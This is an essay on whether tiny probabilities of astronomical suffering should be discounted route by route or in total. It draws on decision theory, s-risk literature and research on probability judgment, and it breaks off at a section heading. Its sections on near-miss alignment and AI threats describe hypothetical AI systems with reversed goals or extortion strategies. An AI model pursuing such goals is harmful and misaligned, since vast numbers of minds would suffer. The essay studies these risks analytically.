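# Whether Many Unlikely Routes to Astronomical Suffering Should Be Discounted Separately or Together

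## Background: ignoring tiny probabilities of astronomical suffering

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all that has existed so far. Writers on the subject describe many specific routes to such suffering, most of which look improbable individually. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, addresses how much weight an improbable catastrophe deserves. The standard answer is to multiply its badness by its probability, however small. Some decision theorists hold instead that an agent should ignore catastrophes below a certain probability.

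The second answer doesn't specify how finely an agent should divide the possibilities, and the finer she divides them, the smaller the probability of each. Twenty routes to astronomical suffering may each be too improbable to count, even though the chance that at least one of them happens is high enough to count.

### Expected value and long shots

Decision theory describes an option as a prospect, which consists of the option's possible outcomes and the probability of each. The expected value of a prospect is the sum, over all its outcomes, of probability times value. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) writes this as EU(X) = Σ p_X(o) · u(o), where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o under prospect X and u(o), its "utility", is a number for how good or bad o is. On the standard theory, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected value.

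Suppose one charity is certain to save one life and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second will probably save nobody, but it saves ten people in expectation, so it ranks higher by expected value. *Expected Value Fanaticism* (Kosonen 2025) extends the example to a charity with a probability of 10^-26 of saving 10^27 lives. This charity also saves ten people in expectation, so it too ranks above the certain rescue.

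The same is true of losses. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) compares 1,000 years of certain suffering with a one-in-a-trillion chance of a much longer period. If the longer period exceeds 10^15 years, the gamble's expected suffering exceeds 1,000 years, so an agent who minimizes expected suffering will choose the certain 1,000 years.

Pascal's Mugging, a case that Nick Bostrom published in 2009, shows how someone could exploit this. A stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to repay him, by magic, with a thousand quadrillion happy days. Pascal is almost sure that the man is lying. But if he thinks the promise has even a one in a quadrillion chance of being true, his ten livres buy 1,000 happy days in expectation, and if that is too few, the stranger can name a bigger number. A threat would work equally well. Kosonen reports one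 reply, from Baumann, that Pascal's confidence in the promise should fall faster than the promised reward grows. This protects Pascal only if his confidence falls fast enough for every number the stranger could name.

The general view behind these verdicts is called fanaticism, the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough value can outweigh any modest value that is certain. Its negative form is the relevant one for s-risks. For any probability p above zero and any finite loss, there is some larger loss such that a probability p of the larger loss, and otherwise nothing, is worse than the smaller loss for certain.

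There is a good argument for fanaticism, even though it sounds like a mistake. Beckstead and Thomas present the argument in terms of years of happy life and note that a negative version exists. The version for misery starts with one certain year of misery. Ten years of misery with probability 0.999 seems worse, since the misery lasts ten times as long and there is only a one in a thousand chance of escaping it. A hundred years with probability 0.999² seems worse again. After 50,000 such steps, the prospect is 10^50,000 years of misery with a probability below one in 10^21. If each step makes things worse, and if "worse than" is transitive (when A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C), then this remote chance is worse than the certain year. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must reject transitivity or find a step at which a tenfold increase in misery no longer makes up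 for reducing its probability by a thousandth.

One way to resist fanaticism is to put a limit on how bad things can get, so that past some point more misery adds almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas think this is a poor way to treat suffering, and they give a counterexample. If a fair coin lands heads, 10^10 people suffer for a year under option A and 10^80 under option B. If it lands tails, one person has one enjoyable day under A and two under B. Someone who thinks that 10^10 sufferers already come close to the limit must prefer B, for the sake of one extra pleasant day. Anyone who finds that absurd but still wants to resist fanaticism has reason to reconsider how to treat tiny probabilities instead.

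### Where the threshold might lie

In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli, a mathematician in Basel, sent the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort a problem that grew into the St. Petersburg game. In Gabriel Cramer's simple version from 1728, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins one coin if that happens on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Every possible length of the game adds half a coin to the expected prize (1/2 × 1, then 1/4 × 2, then 1/8 × 4), so the expected prize is infinite. Yet no sensible person would pay even twenty coins to play. Cramer thought this was because, beyond some enormous sum, more money gives no more pleasure. Bernoulli was the first to look for the explanation in the probabilities.

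In February 1714, Nicolas Bernoulli told Montmort that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls" (Richard Pulskamp's translation in the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*, 2013). In a July 1728 letter to Cramer, he conceded that he could not say where "very small" begins, since it would be odd to ignore a chance of 1/100 but not one of 1/99. He still tried to estimate a threshold. He reasoned that a player who will not pay twenty coins for the game must think it impossible to win 32 or more. The chances of winning 32, 64, 128 and so on are 1/64, 1/128, 1/256 and so on, which sum to 1/32. So the player counts a probability of 1/32 as nothing, and the game is worth two coins to him.

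Bernoulli added up the chances of all the large prizes before ignoring them, whereas any threshold above 1/64 would have excluded them one at a time. The prize of 16 coins has a probability of exactly 1/32, and Bernoulli left it out in 1728 but kept it in 1732, when he valued the game at two and a half coins. The usual convention today settles such borderline cases by having an agent ignore probabilities below the threshold, t, and count those at or above t in full.

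The thresholds proposed since then vary widely. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the probability that a 56-year-old man dies within a day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, because nobody worries about that difference. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, treats fifty tails in a row from a fair coin as negligible, which puts his threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, some 200 billion times lower than Buffon's. He argues that people who maximize expected utility can, with high probability, end up needlessly poor and close to death. He calls ignoring tiny probabilities Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli; it is also commonly called probability discounting.

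Monton holds that an agent ought to discount tiny probabilities. In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, Smith (2014) defends the weaker view that rationality does not require anyone to factor in outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. On his view, an agent may either ignore such outcomes or take them into account, and the threshold can differ between situations. Mitchell Barrington lists some twenty works that endorse some form of discounting. The research organisation Rethink Priorities built discounting into a tool that helps donors divide their giving, and defends the idea in *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*.

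Monton also thinks that each person may, within reason, set her own threshold. That seems reasonable when she is deciding what to risk for herself. Kosonen doubts that it carries over to ethics, where the question is which prospects are better or worse. S-risks illustrate the problem, because the person who picks the threshold will seldom be among those who suffer if she picks badly.

All of these thresholds face a more basic worry. Discounting stops an unlikely outcome from dominating a decision only when its probability is below t. At t or just above it, a large enough loss still outweighs any certain one, so a follower of Monton must take seriously a 1-in-2-quadrillion threat if the threatened suffering is vast enough. Raising t would exclude that threat, but it would also exclude many risks that sensible people insure against. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that any threshold excludes all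 the objectionable unlikely outcomes and nothing else. Making the threshold vague may reduce this problem slightly.

### What happens to the remaining probabilities

Once an agent has set some probabilities to zero, the others no longer add up to one. Bernoulli did not correct for this. He kept four prizes, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, which sum to 15/16. The modern remedy is to conditionalize on none of the ignored possibilities occurring. If those possibilities have a total probability of q, the agent divides every remaining probability by 1 − q, which preserves the ratios between them. Bernoulli's four probabilities become 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, and the game is then worth about 2.13 coins.

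The adjustment is small when q is small. But the agent makes it separately for each option, so when she compares two options she may be supposing that different things won't happen. And when every outcome has a probability below t, q equals one and there is no probability left to rescale. This can happen to any prospect if its outcomes are described finely enough, which Kosonen calls the outcome individuation problem.

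### Outcomes, states and dominance

An outcome is what an option leads to. A state of the world is a way things might be, independent of the choice, that determines what each option leads to. Several states can lead to the same outcome. If any of three states would bring about the same disaster, the probability of the disaster is the sum of the states' probabilities, which can exceed t even if no single state's probability does. A partition divides all the possibilities into parts that do not overlap. Any set of possibilities has many partitions, and the laws of probability give no reason to prefer one over another.

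Statewise dominance, the principle that has caused discounters the most trouble, is also defined in terms of states. It requires an agent to prefer one option to another if it turns out at least as well in every state and better in some state. Suppose two policies have the same results except in one state, with a probability below t, in which the first causes astronomical suffering and the second does not. Statewise dominance favors the second policy, but an agent who sets the probability of that suffering to zero is indifferent between them. Russell, whom Kosonen quotes, writes of such cases that "if dominance reasoning is wrong, then I don't want to be right."

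Monton responds by adding dominance to the theory as a separate rule. He also points out that expected utility theory has a similar fault, because it gives no weight to a state that is possible but has probability zero. A discounter could instead use the ignored possibilities to break ties, which would settle the choice between the two policies correctly, but Kosonen shows that tie-breaking fails in slightly more complicated cases.

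### Twenty routes and one threshold

An invented example makes the question of division concrete. Suppose there are four families of routes to astronomical suffering:

- threats, in which an agent brings about suffering, or prepares to, in order to extort something from others;
- sadistic agents, who want suffering for its own sake;
- near-miss alignment, in which the builders of a powerful AI system give it almost the right goals, with an error that leads to suffering;
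- simulated minds, which someone runs on computers in vast numbers and which can suffer.

Each family has five variants, for twenty in all. Every variant has a probability of 0.05%, and no two of them can happen together, so their probabilities add. The remaining 99% goes to futures without astronomical suffering. The threshold t is 0.5%.

| Level of description | Number of possibilities | Probability of each | Compared with t = 0.5% |
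|---|---|---|---|
| Single variant | 20 | 0.05% | below |
| Family of five variants | 4 | 0.25% | below |
| All routes together | 1 | 1% | above |

These figures are illustrative round numbers, not estimates, and t is fifty times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. Only their proportions matter: each variant has a tenth of the probability t, each family has half of t, and all the routes together have twice t. Dividing every figure by fifty would give the same pattern at Buffon's threshold.

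Suppose each variant would cause a loss of one million units, and a precaution that blocks all twenty would cause a loss of 100. The level of description makes no difference to someone who maximizes expected value. Her expected loss without the precaution is 10,000 whether she counts twenty variants at 500 each, four families at 2,500 each, or one combined risk, so she takes the precaution. A discounter who compares each variant's probability with t ignores all twenty, rescales the other 99% to certainty, and declines the precaution. She does the same if she compares each family's probability. If she compares the probability that any route happens at all, she counts the whole 10,000 and takes the precaution.

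She has the same evidence and the same threshold in all three cases. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that redescription should matter so much, and ask whether an agent with a threshold of one in a billion should treat the offer of one year of happy life as a single certain payoff or as a trillion slightly different payoffs, each with a negligible probability. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that an agent who excludes a possibility also stops caring how improbable it is and how bad it would be. Badness is the whole reason for concern about s-risks, yet a choice of description could lead her to ignore it. A discounter therefore needs a reason, independent of the answer she would like, for applying the threshold to the variant, to the family or to all the routes at once.

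## The proposed routes to astronomical suffering and how likely each is said to be

The four families in the example simplify scenarios that a small group of writers has described in more detail. No s-risk has ever occurred, so these writers reason from history, from how pain evolved and from what future technology might permit. Tobias Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, calls his scenarios informed guesses and doesn't claim they are the most likely.

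Suffering could reach an astronomical scale because the future could contain so many minds. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a trillion of them suffered severely, there would be 10^13 sufferers, more than a thousand times the number of people now alive. A future in which almost everyone is happy could therefore still contain more suffering than all of Earth's history. Baumann considers even present-day factory farming too small to count as an s-risk.

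### Threats

Sotala and Gloor describe how a powerful AI system could create vast numbers of suffering minds, or threaten to, in order to extort concessions from an agent that wants to prevent suffering. Such a threat requires a target that cares about suffering, and it works better the more the target cares. This is a problem for safety research, because giving an AI system the backup goal of reducing suffering would give rival systems a reason to create suffering in order to coerce it.

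Capable agents would usually both do better by settling than by letting a conflict get that far. Jesse Clifton, who wrote a research agenda on conflict and advanced AI for the Effective Altruism Foundation, gives commitment problems as one reason they might not settle. A state that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to honor today's terms later, so a rival that expects to grow weaker may prefer to fight now. This can happen even when both sides have complete information and can divide the stakes in any way they like. Clifton's example explains why wars start, but a threat of astronomical suffering also requires that the threatener gain by carrying it out, perhaps by earning a reputation for not bluffing.

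The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks from AI, thinks strategic threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. It cites the Cold War as evidence that threats can endanger a whole civilization. In a post about its work on systems of several interacting AIs, the Center also ranks several deliberately caused s-risks among the largest in expectation. But a high rank doesn't show that a threat is likely, since even a very improbable one could rank first if enough minds were at stake. Deciding whether to discount these risks therefore requires a separate estimate of their probability.

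### Sadistic and malevolent agents

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, begin with twentieth-century dictators. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler ordered the filming of the executions of men who had plotted to kill him and, according to Albert Speer, watched the film repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann call people malevolent if they show very high levels of sadism, psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends).

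They argue that such people often rise to power, partly because they tend to be obsessed with gaining it. Today a dictator's cruelty ends when he dies or is overthrown. A dictator with an obedient AI system and the technology to copy his mind onto a computer might never die, and might eventually control everything humanity can reach, with nobody left to restrain him.

Althaus and Baumann admit that the historical evidence is hard to interpret. Historians may notice malevolent traits more readily in leaders who did great harm, and political instability or extremist ideology may explain the atrocities better than the leaders' traits do. Althaus and Baumann also say the evidence is fairly weak that malevolent leaders worsen broad risk factors, such as wars between great powers.

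People other than dictators could also cause cruelty on this scale. Baumann adds hatred between groups and the desire for revenge as motives. Sotala and Gloor imagine that the builders of the first superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, instruct it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. They think this would practically guarantee that some owners inflict widespread cruelty. If each of eight billion owners had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so, eight would on average. Sotala and Gloor don't estimate how likely the handover itself is.

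### Near-miss alignment

Alignment is the attempt to give an AI system the goals its builders intend. Brian Tomasik, in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, argues that almost succeeding at this could cause more suffering than failing completely. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to create minds like ours, but one that has learned most of what humans value may create enormous numbers of them, and a small error in its goals could make their lives terrible.

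Tomasik illustrates this with two scenarios. In SignFlip, an AI system has a perfect representation of human values, V, but an error reverses the sign, so the system maximizes −V. It then fills every galaxy it can reach with whatever humans most want to avoid. In principle, a cosmic ray striking the computer's memory could cause the error, though error-correcting memory would prevent that. Tomasik worries slightly more about a programmer's slip. He compares it to a 2016 email in which a member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff meant to call a hackers' message "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", when a gibberish reply would have done no harm.

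In MisconfiguredMinds, which he considers perhaps slightly more realistic, people ask an AI system to create as many happy creatures as possible. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it fills the universe with minds that have severe mental illnesses. There would be much less suffering per mind or per unit of resources than in SignFlip, because the system isn't trying to produce suffering.

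Sotala and Gloor describe a similar error in which the system learns the wrong human values. Some people in Victorian London opposed anesthesia in childbirth because they thought it might cause improper dreams. A system that gave too much weight to such values could treat preventing suffering as unimportant. Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed never giving an AI system a complete description of human values, so that reversing its goals could not direct it towards a state worse than death.

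Tomasik supposes in this essay that, by default, the part of the universe we can affect will contain 10^-6, or one millionth, of the suffering it could contain. This figure is not an estimate of the probability of a near miss. Under this assumption, spreading concern for suffering could prevent at most that millionth. If SignFlip happened, the same concern would lead the system to create the maximum possible suffering, about a million times as much. So spreading concern for suffering would do more harm than good in expectation if the probability of SignFlip were above roughly one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't estimate the probability of SignFlip. A discounter with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would ignore SignFlip even if its probability were ten times the break-even figure.

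He is also unsure whether alignment research reduces the danger. Without any such research, nobody would build a system close enough to human values for a near miss, and perfect research would prevent near misses. The risk is highest somewhere between these extremes, so more research could raise or lower it.

### Simulated minds

Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for harm that a computer system does to minds inside its own computations. Sotala and Gloor report an example from his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, in which an AI system might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in various situations to study human psychology, and then destroy them. It might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth, including the suffering of wild animals.

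Sotala and Gloor consider a related possibility, suffering subroutines, in which the programs that do a system's work suffer. Pain evolved because it guides behavior, and it may be the simplest way to do that. A system indifferent to suffering might therefore build workers that feel pain if they took the fewest resources to make. The workers might have little happiness to compensate. On one psychological theory, negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as flight from danger, while positive ones encourage people to build up skills and resources. A system that needed only obedience from its workers might use only the negative ones.

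Even a system that cared about suffering might allow it in order to colonize space sooner. Bostrom has estimated that each second of delay in colonizing space loses 10^14 potential lives. A system that took this figure literally and aimed only to maximize total happiness might decide not to spend time designing workers that couldn't suffer.

People could also cause astronomical suffering without a superintelligence. Bostrom imagines an economy in which copies of human brains running on computers do most of the work, and notes that anxious or unhappy copies might turn out to be the most productive. Robin Hanson expects such workers to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that his argument relies on happiness and productivity going together.

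The likelihood of all these scenarios depends on what it takes to suffer. An indifferent system will probably create many sufferers by accident if very simple programs can suffer, but fewer if suffering requires something specific, such as a particular kind of self-model.

### Incidental, agential and natural s-risks

Baumann divides s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Incidental s-risks are by-products of agents pursuing some other goal efficiently, as with factory farming today. Agential s-risks arise when someone intends the harm. Natural s-risks, such as wild animals suffering on many planets, involve no powerful agents.

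This division doesn't match the four families. Threats and sadism are agential, but simulated minds can be incidental or agential, depending on whether someone runs them to gain information or to hurt them. MisconfiguredMinds is incidental. SignFlip is harder to place, since the AI system intends the harm but its builders don't. None of the four families includes a natural s-risk. Baumann considers these less worrying than the other kinds, since astronomers have seen no sign of alien life and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering. If humans took wild animals to other planets, he would count the resulting suffering as incidental.

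Writers also sometimes classify the same scenario differently. Baumann lists violent games with sentient characters as an incidental s-risk, because the players want entertainment and the suffering is a by-product. Sotala and Gloor discuss such games under technologies that enable cruelty. They also list extortion as one way mind crime could happen, so a threat that uses simulated victims belongs to two of the four families. The invented example avoids this problem by stipulating that no two variants happen together. Anyone building such a partition from the published scenarios would have to decide where each overlapping case belongs, and those decisions would change the probability of each family.

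Baumann mentions other divisions, including one by victim (humans, other animals or artificial minds) and one between known and unknown s-risks. Medieval scholars could not have anticipated the atomic bomb, and he thinks unknown s-risks may be larger than all his examples together. A list of known routes could therefore miss most of the risk. Nobody can compare an individual unknown route with a threshold, since nobody can describe it, but one can still estimate the probability that some unknown route happens.

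### How likely the writers think s-risks are

These writers mostly compare probabilities in words. Sotala and Gloor claim that s-risks are comparable to human extinction in both severity and probability, but they give no number or time span. They argue mainly from the separate routes and add some general reasons for pessimism. They note that technology has enabled great harm before, including the transatlantic slave trade, and that many undertakings succeed only if many things go right, so a single failure can ruin them.

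Sotala and Gloor also report two arguments against their view. Ben West argues that people are usually lazy rather than evil, so factory farming could end once growing meat from cells became cheaper. Carl Shulman considers civilizations that use some of their resources to produce pleasure or suffering as efficiently as possible. If both take the same resources to produce, even a weak preference for pleasure could lead to far more happiness than suffering. Shulman's argument supports the view that happiness will outweigh suffering, but it doesn't show that astronomical suffering is unlikely. Some civilizations might still produce suffering this efficiently to extort others, and Sotala and Gloor think this makes astronomical suffering more likely.

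In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Sotala said that some people at his own institute thought extreme suffering might be more likely than extinction, though he added that this depended on many assumptions.

In its problem profile *S-risks*, the career-advice group 80,000 Hours takes the opposite view, guessing that outcomes worse than extinction have a very low probability, much lower than extinction itself. Its main reasons are that there may be strong incentives to prevent such outcomes and that agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering. The group uses Baumann's three types to explain how s-risks could happen, but it makes one overall judgment rather than estimating each type and adding them up. It also stresses that nobody knows how likely s-risks are, and that fewer than 50 people work on them.

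Some of this disagreement is about definitions. 80,000 Hours accepts that the future may contain vastly more suffering than Earth's history has, because it may contain many more individuals, but considers a future worse than extinction much less likely. Sotala and Gloor count a future as an s-risk outcome if a small fraction of a huge population suffers terribly, however well everyone else lives. A person could consistently assign a high probability to such a future and a tiny one to a future worse than extinction.

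Both views need a probability of extinction to produce a total. A reader who puts extinction at 1% would get a total of around 1% from Sotala and Gloor's view and a much smaller one from 80,000 Hours'. The writers who give the higher estimates have chosen to work on s-risks. People who believed the risk was high would choose that work whether or not they were right, so these writers' agreement with one another is weak evidence that the risk is high.

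The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* reports the hypothesis that the most likely foreseeable causes of astronomical suffering involve advanced technology used by agents willing to cause massive suffering in pursuit of their goals. It adds that further research may find other causes. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) examines the ethics of dealing with astronomical suffering alongside extinction and other disasters, when measures that reduce one risk may increase another. He calls the risks "purported" in the title, which leaves open how real each one is.

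These two ways of estimating the total also lead to different conclusions about single routes. A common argument for taking s-risks seriously is that they could arise in many unrelated ways. This argument starts with the routes and builds up to a total. Starting with an overall judgment, as 80,000 Hours does, implies only that no route is more probable than the total. Dividing that total among the routes still depends on the same thin evidence about mechanisms.

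### What the routes have in common

The routes to s-risks are somewhat related because most of them share preconditions, mainly digital minds that can suffer, the settlement of space, and very powerful AI. They depend on these preconditions to different degrees. In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor single out space colonization, whether by humans or by an AI system with the wrong goals.

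| Family | Digital minds that can suffer | Space settlement | Very powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Likely, as cheap victims | Increases the scale | Yes, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's scenarios |
| Sadistic agents | Not always, since people and animals can be victims | Increases the scale | Usually, as a ruler's tool |
| Near-miss alignment | Not always | Yes, in Tomasik's scenarios | Yes, by definition |
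| Simulated minds | Yes, by definition | Increases the scale, though one star may be enough | Usually, though people could run the simulations |

The least certain of these may be whether digital minds can suffer. If they can't, the family of routes involving simulated minds is ruled out, and the other families lose most of their potential victims. Humans could still spread wild animals to other planets, and a near-miss system could create biological creatures with miserable lives, though Tomasik points out that there would be far fewer of them than there could be digital minds.

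80,000 Hours thinks that humanity will probably settle space in some sense if it survives and technology keeps advancing. Human extinction wouldn't necessarily prevent space settlement, because an AI system that had killed everyone could continue to develop technology and spread, and could create animals or digital minds that suffer. A high probability of extinction therefore doesn't by itself make astronomical suffering unlikely.

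Because the routes share these preconditions, evidence about one precondition changes the probabilities of many routes at once, which matters when adding the routes together. For example, a proof that no computer program can suffer would lower the probability of mind crime, suffering subroutines and threats against simulated victims.

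## When many small probabilities add up

In the invented example, the twenty variants have a combined probability of 1% only because, by assumption, no two can happen together. The published routes overlap and share preconditions, so the chance that at least one happens could be much smaller than the sum of their probabilities. Those probabilities are also human judgments, which change depending on how a person divides up the possibilities.

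### The range of possible totals

The probability that at least one of several routes happens is never smaller than the largest single probability and never larger than the sum of them all. For routes A₁ to Aₙ:

max P(Aᵢ) ≤ P(at least one route happens) ≤ Σ P(Aᵢ)

The probability that at least one route happens is no lower than the probability of the most probable route and no higher than the sum of all the routes' probabilities, or 1 if the sum is more than 1. The lower limit holds because at least one route has happened whenever the most probable one has. The upper limit holds because the sum counts every future in which a route happens at least once, and counts futures with several routes more than once. This rule requires no knowledge of how the routes are related. It is implicit in George Boole's work of 1854, and Maurice Fréchet derived it explicitly in 1935.

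Suppose the four families still have a probability of 0.25% each but may now happen together. The probability that at least one happens then depends on how they are related.

| Relation between the four families | Probability that at least one happens | Compared with t = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 1% | above |
| Independent | 0.996% | above |
| Two inseparable pairs, which exclude each other | 0.5% | equal, so it counts |
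| All four happen together or not at all | 0.25% | below |

Families are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the others. Each then has a 0.9975 probability of not happening, so the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9975⁴, or 0.996%. This is almost the same as the 1% total for exclusive families because independent rare events seldom happen together. The chance that two particular families both happen is about one in 160,000.

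The total is below t only if the families tend to happen together. The sum of their probabilities, 0.01, is also the average number of families that happen. That average equals the total, the probability that at least one family happens, multiplied by the average number that happen when at least one does. So the total is below 0.5% only if more than two families happen on average when at least one does. The same is true of the twenty variants, since their probabilities also sum to 1%.

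Dependence between the families can therefore change what a discounter does even when it doesn't change the expected value. Suppose each family causes a loss of one million units, and the losses add when several happen. If the families are mutually exclusive, there is a 1% chance of losing one million. If they always happen together, there is a 0.25% chance of losing four million. The expected loss is 10,000 in both cases. Someone who counts all the routes together and ignores totals below t will give up 100 units for the precaution in the first case but not in the second.

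Engineers usually worry about dependence because a common cause can make it more likely that every safeguard fails. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables controlling several safety systems ran close together, and one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Disaster there required every safeguard to fail, whereas astronomical suffering requires only one route to happen. If the probability of each route stays fixed, a common cause therefore makes it less likely that any happens.

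### A precondition that every route needs

Suppose now that every route requires some condition C, which has a probability of 0.4%. For example, if every route needed digital minds as victims, C could be that digital minds can suffer. The probability that at least one route happens is then at most 0.4%, which is below t, however many routes are on the list.

The four families can still have a probability of 0.25% each. Since C has a probability of 0.4%, each family then has a probability of 0.25/0.4, or 62.5%, given C. The families can no longer be mutually exclusive, because four probabilities of 62.5% add up to 250%. If they are independent given C, the probability of at least one is 0.4% × (1 − 0.375⁴), or about 0.392%.

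The effect is clearer with a longer list. Here each variant has a probability of 0.05%, and the last column assumes that the variants are independent once C holds.

| Number of variants | Sum of probabilities | Total if all are independent | Total if all need C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.499% | 0.295% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.995% | 0.372% |
| 100 | 5% | 4.88% | just under 0.4% |

A long list of possible routes to s-risks supports a high total probability only if the routes do not all depend on the same improbable condition. This weakens the argument that s-risks deserve attention because they could arise in so many ways.

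Most shared preconditions would not have this effect, however. If C had a probability of 50%, the total for the four families would be 0.993%, almost the same as the 0.996% for independent families. The total falls below t only if C's probability is below about 0.55%, which is itself almost negligible. 80,000 Hours considers space settlement far more likely than that.

A single family that doesn't need C can also change the result. Suppose C still has a probability of 0.4% and the other three families need it. Sadistic agents don't, because their victims need not be digital, so they keep their independent 0.25%. The total is then about 0.63%, and the discounter must count it. Anyone who wants to dismiss the whole list because of a shared precondition has to check that every route needs it.

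### What happens when a list leaves routes out

These calculations take the probability of each route as given. Nobody can measure these probabilities, so people have to estimate them, usually after reading or writing a list of routes.

Psychologists have used fault trees, which are diagrams that divide a failure into its possible causes, to study how lists affect such judgments. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people why a car might fail to start. Some college students saw a diagram with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Others saw the diagram with three of the named branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused.

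A student who noticed the gaps in a shorter diagram should have moved the share of the missing branches to "all other problems". The researchers calculated what that share should have been from the answers of the students who saw the full diagram. They repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give these results:

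| Participants and diagram | Number of people | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if nothing had been lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full diagram | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief branches | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine branches | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full diagram | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief branches | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

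People gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. The battery's share rose from 26.4% among students with the full diagram to 43.2% among those whose diagram lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The mechanics did somewhat better than the students, but they too gave "all other problems" less than half the share it should have received.

The groups were small, particularly the group of mechanics. The "correct" shares also came from other participants rather than from repair records, so the experiment shows that the answers were inconsistent but not which were closer to the truth. But a second study repeated the result. More relevant here, it also found that people who saw a shorter, incomplete diagram gave a lower estimate of the total probability that the car would fail to start.

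Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that people underestimated "all other problems" mainly because they failed to think of causes the diagram didn't name. Ambiguity about which branch a cause belonged to made the error worse. They also varied how credible the diagram's cover story was, to test whether people trusted it to include everything important, and found that credibility did not explain the error. With s-risks, some routes are probably still unknown and others fit more than one family. An estimator who adds a line for unknown routes and treats it as the students treated "all other problems" will therefore make it too small.

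### What happens when a list names more routes

A longer list has the opposite effect. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a cause more important when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by proposing that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has some degree of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of hypothesis A, as against hypothesis B, is

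s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If a person divides a hypothesis A into two exclusive parts, A₁ and A₂, and considers each explicitly, the parts' combined support is at least as great as the support for A and usually greater. Psychologists call this division "unpacking". Unpacking A raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative hypothesis, B, lowers it.

This could move an estimate across the threshold t. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an estimator finds 0.4 units of support for "astronomical suffering" and 99.6 for "no astronomical suffering". Her judged probability is 0.4%, which is below t. She then considers the four families by name and finds 0.2 units of support for each, or 0.8 in total. Her judged probability rises to 0.8/100.4, or about 0.8%, which is above t, although she has learned nothing new about the world. If she also divided the better futures into several kinds,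 and their support doubled to 199.2, her estimate would return to 0.4%. Writers on s-risks rarely do this. They describe many specific ways for the future to go badly but treat the good outcomes as a single remainder.

Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed the theory's main predictions. The probabilities people gave to two complementary hypotheses added up to one, but when there were more hypotheses, people gave the whole a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they gave its parts. The gap was larger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, and larger when the evidence fitted the hypotheses well. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky looked further at the influence of evidence and again found that people generally give a union of separate events a lower probability than the sum of those they give the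 parts. People who estimate s-risks are badly placed on both counts, since they have no frequencies to work from and often read detailed stories that make each route seem plausible.

Unpacking a category into examples can also lower its estimated probability. Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that naming unusual examples could have this effect, apparently because people then thought about those weak examples instead of the typical ones. A list of s-risks that began with a cosmic ray reversing an AI system's goals might make the whole category seem less likely. When unpacking does raise an estimate, the higher estimate may be the better one, because the list may have reminded the estimator of a real danger she had overlooked.

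There is also evidence that people overestimate individual rare dangers. Slovic and colleagues report a study in which participants were told how many people die in motor vehicle accidents in the United States each year, then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. According to public records, the ten rarest causes, from smallpox to tornadoes, killed 201 people a year in total. The participants' estimates for those ten add up to 1,797, about nine times as many, but the participants greatly underestimated deaths from common diseases such as diabetes. Someone who adds up many estimates of small probabilities may therefore be adding up many overestimates. However, people have at least heard of deaths from tornadoes, and it is unclear how far the finding applies to events that have never happened.

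### The pull towards equal probabilities

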